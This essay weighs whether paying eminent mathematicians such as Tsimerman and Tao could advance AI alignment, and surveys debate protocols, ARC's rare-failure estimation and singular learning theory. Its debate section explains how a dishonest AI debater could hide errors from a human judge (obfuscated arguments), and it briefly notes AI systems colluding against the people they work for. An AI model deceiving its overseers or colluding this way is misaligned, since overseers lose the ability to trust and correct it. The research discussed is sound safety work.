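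Another LessWrong user wrote that MIRI had paid Edward Kmett $400,000 a year for years to work on explainable AI in Haskell, a programming language he is well known for. The user cited no document for the salary. If the claim is right, MIRI was willing to pay a star programmer nearly as much as Aaronson had said his family might need. Kmett may have wanted to do the work anyway, so the claim doesn't show that money changed his mind. The user didn't describe what came of the work.

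The same user thought people were overestimating MIRI's wealth, and estimated its funds at about $10 million, enough for only two of Colbourn's basic fellowships. Others replied that donors would surely pay for a promising hire, and the user agreed that a project with a convincing 1% chance of solving alignment could probably raise $1 million a year, and maybe $10 million. But the user suspected that MIRI expected expensive outsiders to do more harm than good, and remarked that Tesla doesn't pay famous mathematicians billions to solve self-driving.

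Aaronson's case shows that an eminent theorist in mid-career will sometimes leave his field for AI safety and produce competent work within months. A funder can't work out the acceptance rate from it, because nobody knows how many similar people turned OpenAI down. Acceptances are also more likely to become public than refusals. A company has good reason to announce that it has recruited a well-known professor, but when a mathematician declines, neither side has much reason to tell anyone. The few public cases therefore probably make eminent researchers look more willing than they are.

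Even so, the case suggests that a funder could spend less by approaching only people who have said publicly what would interest them. If half of them accepted and each cost $500,000, the worked example would break even at a 0.12% chance of useful work instead of 1.2%.

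## Fields medallists and AI companies in 2026

In 2026 a Fields medallist moved into AI safety, though apparently not because a funder offered him millions of dollars. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, announced on the day he won the medal that he was joining OpenAI. Less than seven weeks later he launched an institute to bring other mathematicians into AI safety. That week, 25 other medallists, including Tao, publicly objected to what AI companies were doing to mathematics.

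### How Tsimerman came to AI safety

In 2025 Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans into five categories. The killing is either unintentional or intended by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one that matches.

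The paper illustrates the categories with stories. In the story for the unintentional category, robots gain legal rights and take over the economy. Solar panels for machines then become more profitable than farms, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the story about states, leaders program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line, and a series of small violations grows into a world war. Critch and Tsimerman wanted to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it could happen. They deliberately offered no solutions, because any solution gives somebody the power to prevent such events, and they considered who should hold that power a political question.

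The paper has no theorems, and its list is complete only by definition, so it shows little about what a great mathematician can add to alignment. It does show that Tsimerman took the danger seriously a year before he joined OpenAI. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he had watched AI with growing concern for about a decade.

Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), a profile published on the day of the award, reported that he had shifted his research towards AI safety and that, instead of ordinary conferences, he was organising events to prepare mathematicians for AI. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared they would train for careers that might not exist. He expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years.

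Tsimerman received the Fields Medal in Philadelphia on 23 July. When the four winners were asked afterwards what they would do next, he said, "I'll be starting a position at OpenAI." Of the other three, one planned to keep working on partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI and one had no idea, according to *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026).

Cohen described Tsimerman's move as a leave of absence, and the notes to his interview on TOE, a podcast hosted by Curt Jaimungal, also called it temporary, though some reports said he was leaving the university for good. Formally, then, the arrangement resembles Aaronson's in 2022. Neither Tsimerman's pay nor how OpenAI recruited him appears to be public.

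### What moved him

Tsimerman's main stated reason is the danger of AI. He told the Toronto Star that no question today matters more than AI safety, and that he could do the most about it inside a machine-learning lab (Rieger, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*).

QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that he also told the press conference he did not expect his old profession, mathematics, to survive in its present form. In a post on X in May, he had written that his research area would disappear if someone proved the Zilber–Pink conjecture, which dominates it. Everyone in the area would then have to look for new problems, which he called disorienting and exhausting. Days before he won the medal, a student of his who works at Anthropic had used an AI model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which gave him a recent example of how quickly a conjecture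 can be settled.

If he moved because of the danger, a funder can recruit a medallist with good arguments. If he moved mainly because mathematics was losing its appeal, the same arguments might have failed five years earlier, and might fail now with a colleague who still expects to enjoy mathematics for decades.

The prospect of higher pay had not drawn him away from mathematics before. In graduate school he did a two-month internship at Jane Street, a trading firm, and worked part time for another investment firm. He liked the hard problems, the clever colleagues and the clear measure of success, but he found mathematical research freer and, like Tao, preferred to stay in mathematics. He was a student at the time, though, and nobody has reported what either firm would have paid to keep him.

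A prize, however, did change what Tsimerman worked on. Quanta Magazine reports that about two years before he won the Fields Medal, he realised he had a real chance and let himself become obsessed with it. He dropped the side projects he did for fun and chose work he thought would impress the judges. With one co-author, he spent months on dense calculations he had been avoiding. The medal pays little, so he presumably did this for the prestige. This is encouraging for Colbourn, who hoped a fellowship could become prestigious enough to attract people. But Tsimerman was choosing only between topics within mathematics, and a new fellowship would take many years to gain anything like the Fields Medal's standing.

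After Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, there was no bigger prize in mathematics for him to win. He had been in a similar position at 16, when he stopped entering mathematics competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reasoning that he could only spoil his record. Borjas and Doran found that medallists tend to stray further from their old subjects after they win. But the medal can't be the whole explanation, because Tsimerman wrote the paper with Critch before he learned in January 2026 that he had won.

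Tsimerman's case refutes the view that mathematicians of this rank can't be interested in AI safety. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that Yudkowsky's advisers made about money, because the problem already interested him. Testing whether money can persuade uninterested mathematicians would require making a large offer to a medallist who had shown no sign of caring about AI risk.

Tsimerman would not have qualified for Colbourn's fellowship, which was for people otherwise unlikely to work on AI alignment. A funder that paid him $5 million to change subject would have paid for a move he was about to make anyway.

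### Whether the job wastes his talent

Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, wrote on X that it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The joke only makes sense if safety work at OpenAI would use little of what makes Tsimerman exceptional.

Comments by Tsimerman and others offer a reply. Cohen reports that Tsimerman took the job as a researcher and isn't giving up mathematics. He wants to use its formal language and verification methods to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions. And if AI does overtake mathematicians within two years, staying in number theory could waste his talent too.

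His record also suggests that he adapts better than most specialists. He looks for areas where he can use techniques that the experts there don't have, which he calls "the golden goose". In 2018 he and two colleagues used methods from his earlier work in number theory to prove a conjecture Phillip Griffiths made in the 1970s about a distant branch of geometry. Peter Sarnak, his doctoral supervisor, said Tsimerman could learn anything, and that he built theories as well as solving problems. Some LessWrong users preferred Scholze to Tao because they thought alignment needed theory-builders.

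However, all those moves were within pure mathematics, where a proof settled whether the borrowed technique had worked. Tsimerman says that he most enjoys solving hard problems before anyone else, and that a mathematician working on one just wants to win. Alignment researchers don't agree on what would count as winning, so he is close to the kind of recruit Yudkowsky worried about, someone who excels where the feedback is clear.

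Tsimerman, by contrast, thinks mathematicians are suited to alignment work. He told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are very comfortable trying to build something when they don't know the answers. His own training partly supports this. His supervisor, Sarnak, kept giving him problems that were too hard, and he would come back months later having got nowhere. But those problems were precisely stated, and Sarnak could tell him why they were difficult. It is much too early to judge from his work in his new job whether he is right.

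### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

In early September Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and will serve as scientific director. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is providing an initial $10 million. Colbourn's Plan B aimed to raise the same amount for an approach to Tao, and this funding is probably the closest an AI-risk funder has come to the proposed offer. But the money is for an institute, and the plan differs from Colbourn's in most other respects.

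| | Colbourn's fellowship | MAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Stars who would otherwise be unlikely to work on alignment | Up to 30 mathematics faculty at a time |
| Length | A year, or as little as three months | A semester |
| Money | $5 million per person in the basic version | $10 million to start the whole institute |
| Place | Mostly at home | The San Francisco Bay Area |
| Introduction to the subject | Two-week retreat | Seminars, working groups and guest lectures |
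| Results | Confidential reports to a small committee | Fast publication, including lecture notes and blogs |

MAISI's first full research semester begins in January 2027. It does not appear to have announced whom it has recruited or what it will pay its visitors. If it spent the entire $10 million on 30 people in one semester, that would be about $333,000 each, including staff and premises. Colbourn's basic rate would come to $2.5 million each for half a year, so MAISI would need to raise much more money to pay that many people anything close to it.

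On the earlier assumptions about value, the lower cost makes MAISI look like a better bet than a single star. A success in the worked example was worth $500 million, so spending $10 million breaks even at a 2% chance of one success. If each of 30 visitors is one in 30,000 at mathematics, and mathematical and alignment ability have a correlation of 0.5, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of them is more than four standard deviations above average in alignment. The chance for a single star who is one in a million at mathematics is 3%. These figures overstate MAISI's prospects, since someone with the ability might not succeed in one semester. But even if only one in ten such people succeeded, the institute would slightly more than break even, before counting any harm.

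A mathematician who goes to MAISI for roughly ordinary pay is likely to be interested in the subject, so adverse selection should be less of a problem than with a $5 million fee. The invitation will also come from a colleague. Mathematicians have much more reason to listen to Tsimerman than Tao had to listen to P., because Tsimerman left a very successful line of research to work on AI safety.

The proposal's main drawback is the time it would take from experienced alignment researchers, who are already in short supply. Tsimerman wants to bring newcomers up to speed quickly on existing theories, and 30 professors who are new to the field would need a good deal of teaching.

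Tsimerman's publication plans also carry a risk. MAISI will bypass academic peer review when it would slow the work, which he sees as a race against AI's growing capabilities. Although he loves to be first, he says MAISI doesn't care about credit and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before it opened. Speed makes sense if little time is left, but without reviewers, the rest of the field would have to find the mistakes.

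#### Whether he is still at OpenAI

It is unclear whether Tsimerman still works at OpenAI, which he had called the best place for his work. When MAISI launched, Hemmadi wrote that Tsimerman had taken leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI. Two days later, Be Giant called him a Toronto professor who was shifting his focus to MAISI, and described the institute as unaffiliated with any larger institution or company. Neither reported that he had left OpenAI. He may work at both OpenAI and MAISI, or he may have left OpenAI after a short time.

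He has continued to argue for the subject in public. In an abstract for *AI Safety and Mathematics*, a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, he wrote that even if people solve the problems of security and policy, it will still be extremely hard to direct a superintelligent system to act in ways we would call safe or good. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), an essay TIME published on 30 November, he argued that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundations rigorously. Such an essay may persuade mathematicians that the subject deserves their attention, but Aaronson had wanted a specific technical question before he would move.

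### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), in which 25 Fields medallists declared that the goals of AI companies and those of the mathematical community are "severely misaligned". The signatories include Scholze and Kontsevich, who had both been mentioned as possible recruits to alignment. Tsimerman did not sign it.

The signatories used the word to criticise what AI companies want, whereas alignment researchers use it to describe AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. AI companies treat famous open problems as a benchmark, but the signatories value them mainly because the search for a solution leads people to new ideas. They thought that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which those ideas develop. They also objected that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up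 or enough credit to earlier work, and leave mathematicians to make the results understandable.

The signatories described their trouble as an example of a wider problem for society, which is how to keep sight of what work is for when AI changes how people do it. They didn't mention extinction. An AI-risk funder would still have something in common with them, since people in AI safety also worry about companies racing ahead without regard for other people's interests. But the signatories may also feel that mathematics needs them more than ever, and be even less willing to leave it for a year.

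Tao had dealt with AI companies before this. In March, according to OpenAI, he and the company's Mark Chen publicly discussed how AI could help mathematicians, as well as attribution and the danger of relying on results that nobody has understood. A month later, according to UCLA Samueli, he was one of the recipients of the grant for an AI research partner. He seems willing to work on AI when the aim is to help mathematics.

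By Tao's account, the declaration grew out of about a week of discussions. Its 25 signatories are more than a third of the 68 people who have ever been awarded the Fields Medal. This shows that eminent mathematicians will act on a problem with AI, unpaid and at short notice, when it threatens something they care about. But agreeing on a statement takes far less time than a year of research, so it is only weak evidence that they would do alignment research.

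### Advisers who take no payment

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The members advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, publish their recommendations and accept no payment. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of new mathematical results.

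Hairer, who had also signed the declaration, explained his decision in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). He first stressed the group's independence, saying that members receive no money, that the institute provides their technical support, and that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly beyond obvious confidentiality. He expected AI companies to spin whatever the group said, and knew they could ignore its advice. But he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain about bad practice afterwards. He also thought it would be hypocritical to turn down a chance to talk so soon after calling for urgent action. By then nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration.

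One reader, Jerome Buzzi, objected that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had cared, and wondered whether the group's energy would be better spent organising mathematicians. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, about two weeks after the group's launch, according to Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?*.

A fee from OpenAI would have been a handicap for these nine people, because they claim to represent the interests of mathematicians, many of whom would have stopped trusting them if they took it. An alignment fellow doesn't need that trust to do research. But Tsimerman hopes mathematics can provide a very high level of assurance that AI systems won't act in unintended ways, and people will be slower to accept such assurances from someone the developer pays. A fellow who may have to report that a system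 is unsafe also has a good reason to prefer independent funding.

### Where the money comes from

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with the rapid rise of AI in their field. The sum would pay for three of Colbourn's basic fellowships. The foundation, which James Simons of Renaissance Technologies set up with his wife, Marilyn, has long been a major supporter of mathematics. AI companies that want to repair relations with mathematicians have turned to an organisation that mathematicians already know. But the money is meant to support mathematics, so mathematicians who welcome it might not accept money to leave the field.

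Colbourn would have accepted either an academic institute or a billionaire as the offer's backer. After September 2026 the institute looks like the better choice, at least for mathematicians who signed the declaration, and especially if the billionaire got rich from AI. Mathematicians may not see an AI-risk funder as independent, even if it sees itself that way. Coefficient Giving once gave OpenAI $30 million, and much of the new money for AI safety may come from Anthropic shares. A funder could address this by disclosing where its money comes from, letting a university or an institute run by mathematicians choose the fellows, and promising in writing that fellows can criticise any company, including those whose shares paid for the fellowship.

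## What mathematicians could work on, and what such work has produced

A mathematician who accepted the offer would still need a problem to work on. The person at MIRI whom David Manheim consulted thought AI safety had no good, well-defined mathematical questions. The mathematician Lionel Levine tries to supply some in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), which he wrote to recruit his colleagues. He arranged it by branch of mathematics so that they could turn to their own, and ended each section with at least one open problem that requires no experience of AI safety.

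One of these problems comes from logic. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A group that included Christiano and Yudkowsky proved that two such programs do cooperate, even though each seems to need the other to decide first.

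Their proof uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so the theorem applies. Levine asks how long the proofs have to be, because a real program can't search forever.

A logician could start on that question now and would know when they had answered it. It is much less clear how far the answer would help with alignment. The theorem covers programs that can prove things about each other, but nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do, even with access to all its parameters. Levine also warns that AI systems able to read each other's code might collude against the people they work for. Other researchers have started with how companies supervise,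 test and train AI systems, and looked for mathematics that would help.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Companies train their models partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. This stops working when the raters can't tell whether an answer is right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI proposed having two AIs argue about the answer in front of a human judge. They used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to show that a weak judge could in principle settle very hard questions this way.

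Suppose one AI, the solver, reports the result of a computation with a million steps, and another, the critic, disputes it. The judge has no time to check a million steps, so the solver states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the critic chooses which half to dispute. They divide that half in the same way, which leaves 250,000 steps, and continue until only one step is left, after about 20 rounds. The judge checks that step. A computation with a billion steps would take only ten more rounds.

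A debate about software might go the same way. The critic says that one function in a large program returns a wrong value, and the argument narrows to which version of a library the program uses, which a person can check without understanding the program.

All this assumes that the critic can find the mistake. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in June 2026 that Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules before reaching one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

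Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding the factors would take far too long. A dishonest solver claims that the number is prime and divides the claim into ten: it has no factors in the lowest tenth of the range of possible factors, none in the next tenth, and so on. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which.

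*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic an easier job. One AI, the prover, still divides the claim into parts, but the critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It then divides that part further, and the estimator gives new probabilities. If these imply that the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

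In the prime example, if one of the ten claims is false, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it hides the mistake among ten more claims in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains very little reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that can keep the prover's reward low on average without vastly more computing power.

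An honest prover can also lose, because the estimator can defeat a good argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only arguments that survive small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's sensitivity to errors with a number, ρ. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong at the same time to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs every part to be right, ρ equals the number of parts.

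In the million-step computation, each claim divides into two halves that must both be right, so ρ is 2. The reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover shrinks by a factor of ρ in each round, and after 20 rounds it is less than a millionth of its original size. Developers might need about a million debates to get a useful training signal, so debate would save them little or nothing compared with checking every step.

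The method does better on arguments that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. With ten parts to each claim and a ρ of 4, six rounds would cover a million details, and about 4,000 debates might be enough. But the theorem's upper bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra part, or about a billionfold for ten parts. A practical system might need far less computation, but nobody has shown that it would.

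In June 2026, Irving still saw no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He added that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, so experiments on them can't show how debate between much stronger systems would go. No company is known to have trained a deployed model with the prover-estimator method.

None of the six people who wrote the paper is a famous mathematician. Irving did the work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras are at Google DeepMind. The other three, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, are theoretical computer scientists at universities in California and Texas. They found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Scott Aaronson's grant from Coefficient Giving supports Li, so Aaronson carried out at least part of his plan to raise money for AI safety research after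 leaving OpenAI.

### Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

A company normally tests a model by running it many times and counting the failures. If the model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure, but a popular product would still fail every day. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, wants to estimate the probability of such rare failures by analysing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

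*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate how likely a small language model is to produce a rare output. Searching for inputs that might cause the output worked best. Extrapolating from the model's internal scores for each possible output worked less well but still beat ordinary random tests.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns to a case simple enough for proofs, a basic network whose weights are random numbers. ARC's researchers wanted to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs without running it on any. They knew the distribution of the inputs, so they calculated how each layer of the network would change it. Tracking the whole distribution would take too long, so they tracked only the averages, how the values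 vary together and, for more accuracy, terms that describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for wide networks of a fixed depth, their best method can reach a given high accuracy about n times as fast as random sampling, where n is the number of units in each layer. In their experiments with 256 units per layer, it was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. The most detailed version did worse than sampling for networks with eight.

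The results on rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues' method used as much compute as running a network with four hidden layers 5,695 times. For any event rarer than one in 5,695, an estimate from that many runs would be worse than guessing zero. Their method had a typical error of under 30% for events a hundred times rarer, at about one in 570,000. It also beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly as rare as one in 57 million.

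This problem is precise and relevant, but the solution doesn't yet cover trained networks, which are the only ones people use. Training gives the weights a structure that random numbers lack. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as part structure and part randomness, and they cite Tao's lecture on that division, given at the 2006 congress where he won the Fields Medal. A funder with one question for Tao would have good reason to ask how to extend his idea to trained networks. ARC's method also needs an exact description of the inputs, which is possible for board games or formal mathematics but not for what people might type into a chatbot.

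Christiano is the best known of the six people who did this work, and his background is in theoretical computer science. One of the lead authors, Wilson Wu, held a US fellowship for graduate students. The paper also cites work that Aaronson and a co-author published in 2025, after he had left OpenAI, on a related conjecture about wide random networks. Aaronson seems to have stayed interested in the subject after his paid work there ended.

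ARC's researchers have trained a very small network using their estimates instead of random samples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than the standard method. They hope developers could eventually use such estimates to train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurred during training, but the work has not changed how anyone trains or tests deployed models.

### Singular learning theory

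Singular learning theory draws on more advanced mathematics than debate or ARC's estimates. Sumio Watanabe developed it to analyze statistical models using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. He relied on a theorem that helped Heisuke Hironaka win a Fields Medal in 1970.

Many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. In a model with two parameters where only their sum matters, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, so the model behaves as if it had one parameter. The theory measures this with a number called the local learning coefficient, λ. Some parameter settings near the trained one have an error within a small amount ε of the trained model's. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this set of settings shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ.

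Each direction in which the error rises as the square of the distance adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which the error rises more slowly, as the fourth power, adds only 1/4, and one in which it doesn't change adds nothing. The two-parameter model therefore has a λ of 1/2, whereas the usual count would give 1.

Researchers hope to use this geometry to learn how training data shapes what happens inside a network. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that this matters for safety because most alignment methods work by changing the training data. Developers therefore need to know what structures the data will create inside a model and how those structures will make it behave in new situations. The paper also considers two objections, that alignment may not require this understanding and that researchers may not be able to get it.

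Some early evidence comes from *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how parts of a small language model, with 14 million parameters, would respond to small changes in its training data. It found 510 groups that people could make sense of, each made up of text fragments that affected the model in similar ways. One group contained exponents in formulas, and another contained abbreviations with full stops. About half of the groups matched features that a different method had found. *Patterning* (2026) then proposed choosing a behaviour first and calculating what training data would produce it.

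Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied this to a reward model with nine billion parameters. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during its training, and they tend to favour long answers with elaborate formatting. Wang and colleagues estimated how each pair of answers in the training data affected this bias, changed each pair's weight, and retrained the model. The table shows how often the model preferred the better answer.

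| Test | Original data | Reweighted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Average of these tests | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| Separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The new model relied less on style but was no better overall at picking the better answer. A version with more detailed targets raised the average by 1.7 points but scored 4.3 points lower on the separate benchmark. An existing method that needs no retraining had already gained up to 13.2 points on the hardest test with another model, so this task may not have required singular learning theory.

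Wang and colleagues' explanation of a side effect may be more useful for safety. The new model had become much worse at judging responses to sensitive requests that an AI should answer. They traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with a further experiment. If developers could trace more dangerous behaviour to its training data in the same way, they would have a good reason to use the method, but nobody has reported using it on a deployed chatbot.

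Three computer scientists at UCLA, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), tested the theory in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first switched off parts of a language model to find which ones it uses to match brackets, a method that doesn't depend on the theory. They then checked whether the geometry changed when a part became more or less important. Over 154 stages of training, the typical correlation was 0.51, but much of this came from a trend across the whole model.

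Ji and colleagues used a standard measure of curvature, which describes how steeply the error rises when the parameters change. Near a trained network, estimates of the learning coefficient depend on this curvature plus some corrections, so researchers still have to show how much the more advanced theory adds. The usual way of estimating the coefficient also moved the parameters so far that the model's predictions changed, and it therefore no longer measured the original model's surroundings.

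Pure mathematicians have plenty to do here. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding the coefficient is generally difficult and that each kind of model requires its own analysis. But a three-layer network is far simpler than a modern chatbot. The theory's exact results also describe Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they fit the data, whereas companies adjust one set of parameters in small steps.

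Daniel Murfet, who leads much of this work, comes closest to the kind of recruit Colbourn wanted. He gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment, but he isn't a Fields medallist, and there is no sign that anyone offered him millions of dollars to move.

### What funders already pay for

In 2026 Irving, Murfet and several colleagues founded Resolution, a non-profit that combines work on debate and singular learning theory. In their launch announcement, they wrote that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the largest models. Funders should take this seriously because the founders have good reason to judge the field generously. Even excellent mathematics by a medallist would probably face the same difficulty.

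Irving blames this partly on the AI companies, which he says do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. He thinks experiments on today's models could miss problems that appear only in systems more capable than people. If he is right, the lack of practical results so far doesn't show that theory is useless, but it does make the value of theory hard to judge in advance.

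Governments already fund this kind of research through ordinary grants. Irving's team at the AI Security Institute ran the £30 million Alignment Project, which opened in 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The whole programme cost about the same as eight of Colbourn's basic fellowships, and one fellowship would cost nearly four times as much as the largest grant. The project helped pay for ARC's work on random networks. Irving (2025) also described a London conference that the institute held for both newcomers to alignment and people experienced in it. The conference was similar to the retreat Colbourn wanted, but did not end with a huge fee.

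ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to back safety guarantees with mathematical proofs. The programme's early grants for theory went largely to university researchers in fields such as category theory and logic. These programmes are open to professors, but a grant often pays for younger people to do much of the work, as Aaronson's grant does for Li. The programmes may therefore expand the field without taking much of any eminent person's time.

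Resolution is a much larger investment. Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, a job-board profile, puts its initial funding at $160 million, enough for 32 of Colbourn's fellowships. The founders plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to spend heavily on computing. They want experienced researchers and don't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. They also say that a shortage of experienced people to start new teams is one limit on how much funders can spend. That is some support for recruiting senior mathematicians, but they may prefer the permanent research group Resolution can offer to a year's fee.

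### Attracting mathematicians with problems

If mathematicians mainly want interesting questions, a funder could spend its money on finding them. Colbourn suggested paying people to formulate problems that would nerd-snipe top researchers, and thought the university hosting his proposed fellowship could do some of this work. The $5 million he proposed to pay one fellow could instead pay ten people $500,000 each to write problems for a year. Many mathematicians can also work on a good problem at once, and can continue after the money runs out.

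Aaronson had said he would need a technical question before he would work on alignment, although it seemed to Colbourn that a serious offer from OpenAI was enough. In the LessWrong discussion that P. started, the user with a background in mathematics said that alignment had long seemed speculative and not concrete enough to academics, and thought that respected academics would know how to present it so that it interested top mathematicians. Another advantage of a precise statement is that a capable outsider can discover that it is wrong, as Chen, Li and Xun's correction shows.

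However, someone has to write the precise statement, and that may be the hardest part. In Levine's example, an AI tool for proving inequalities might correctly prove something weaker than its user wanted because its designers had defined the task badly. In the same way, a company might want its recommendations to benefit users but measure only how long users stay on the site, and end up showing them whatever makes them angry. Levine thinks mathematicians can help most by defining and measuring what people want from AI before anyone trains a system. Resolution's founders similarly suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

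The mistake in the debate theorem was in a definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had defined a stable argument by how likely each part was to be true given the others, and the corrected definition uses each part's probability on its own. Someone like Scholze, who is known for finding the right framework for a subject, might be unusually good at choosing such definitions. That is the best argument for seeking out eminent mathematicians rather than giving problems to whoever can solve them.

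But the people who posed the most useful problems so far knew AI or debate firsthand. Barnes discovered obfuscated arguments by watching people argue, and Irving says it was easy to write down a theoretical version afterwards. A number theorist working mostly from home, as Colbourn proposed, would be unlikely to make a discovery like that. They would have a better chance working alongside people who run experiments, probably for more than a year.

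Eminent mathematicians can also contribute without being hired. Alignment researchers found Hironaka's and Tao's ideas in published work that the two men had done for other purposes. A funder could begin by paying an ARC researcher to write a few pages for Tao explaining the problem of trained networks, which would cost a tiny fraction of what a fellowship does. Money could free Tao's time to work on the problem if it interested him, but the advice Yudkowsky received suggests that $5 million wouldn't help much if it didn't. Tsimerman's institute will soon test the same approach on a larger scale.

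## Whether AI that proves theorems changes the case

Colbourn defended the $5 million fee as the price of the best thinking anyone could buy. That made sense when only a few people could do mathematics at the highest level, but in 2026 AI systems began to do it too.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI was testing the model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's questions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten more results on long-standing open problems, in subjects from group theory to coding theory.

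On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it as the claim that the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error never much larger than the square root of n. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

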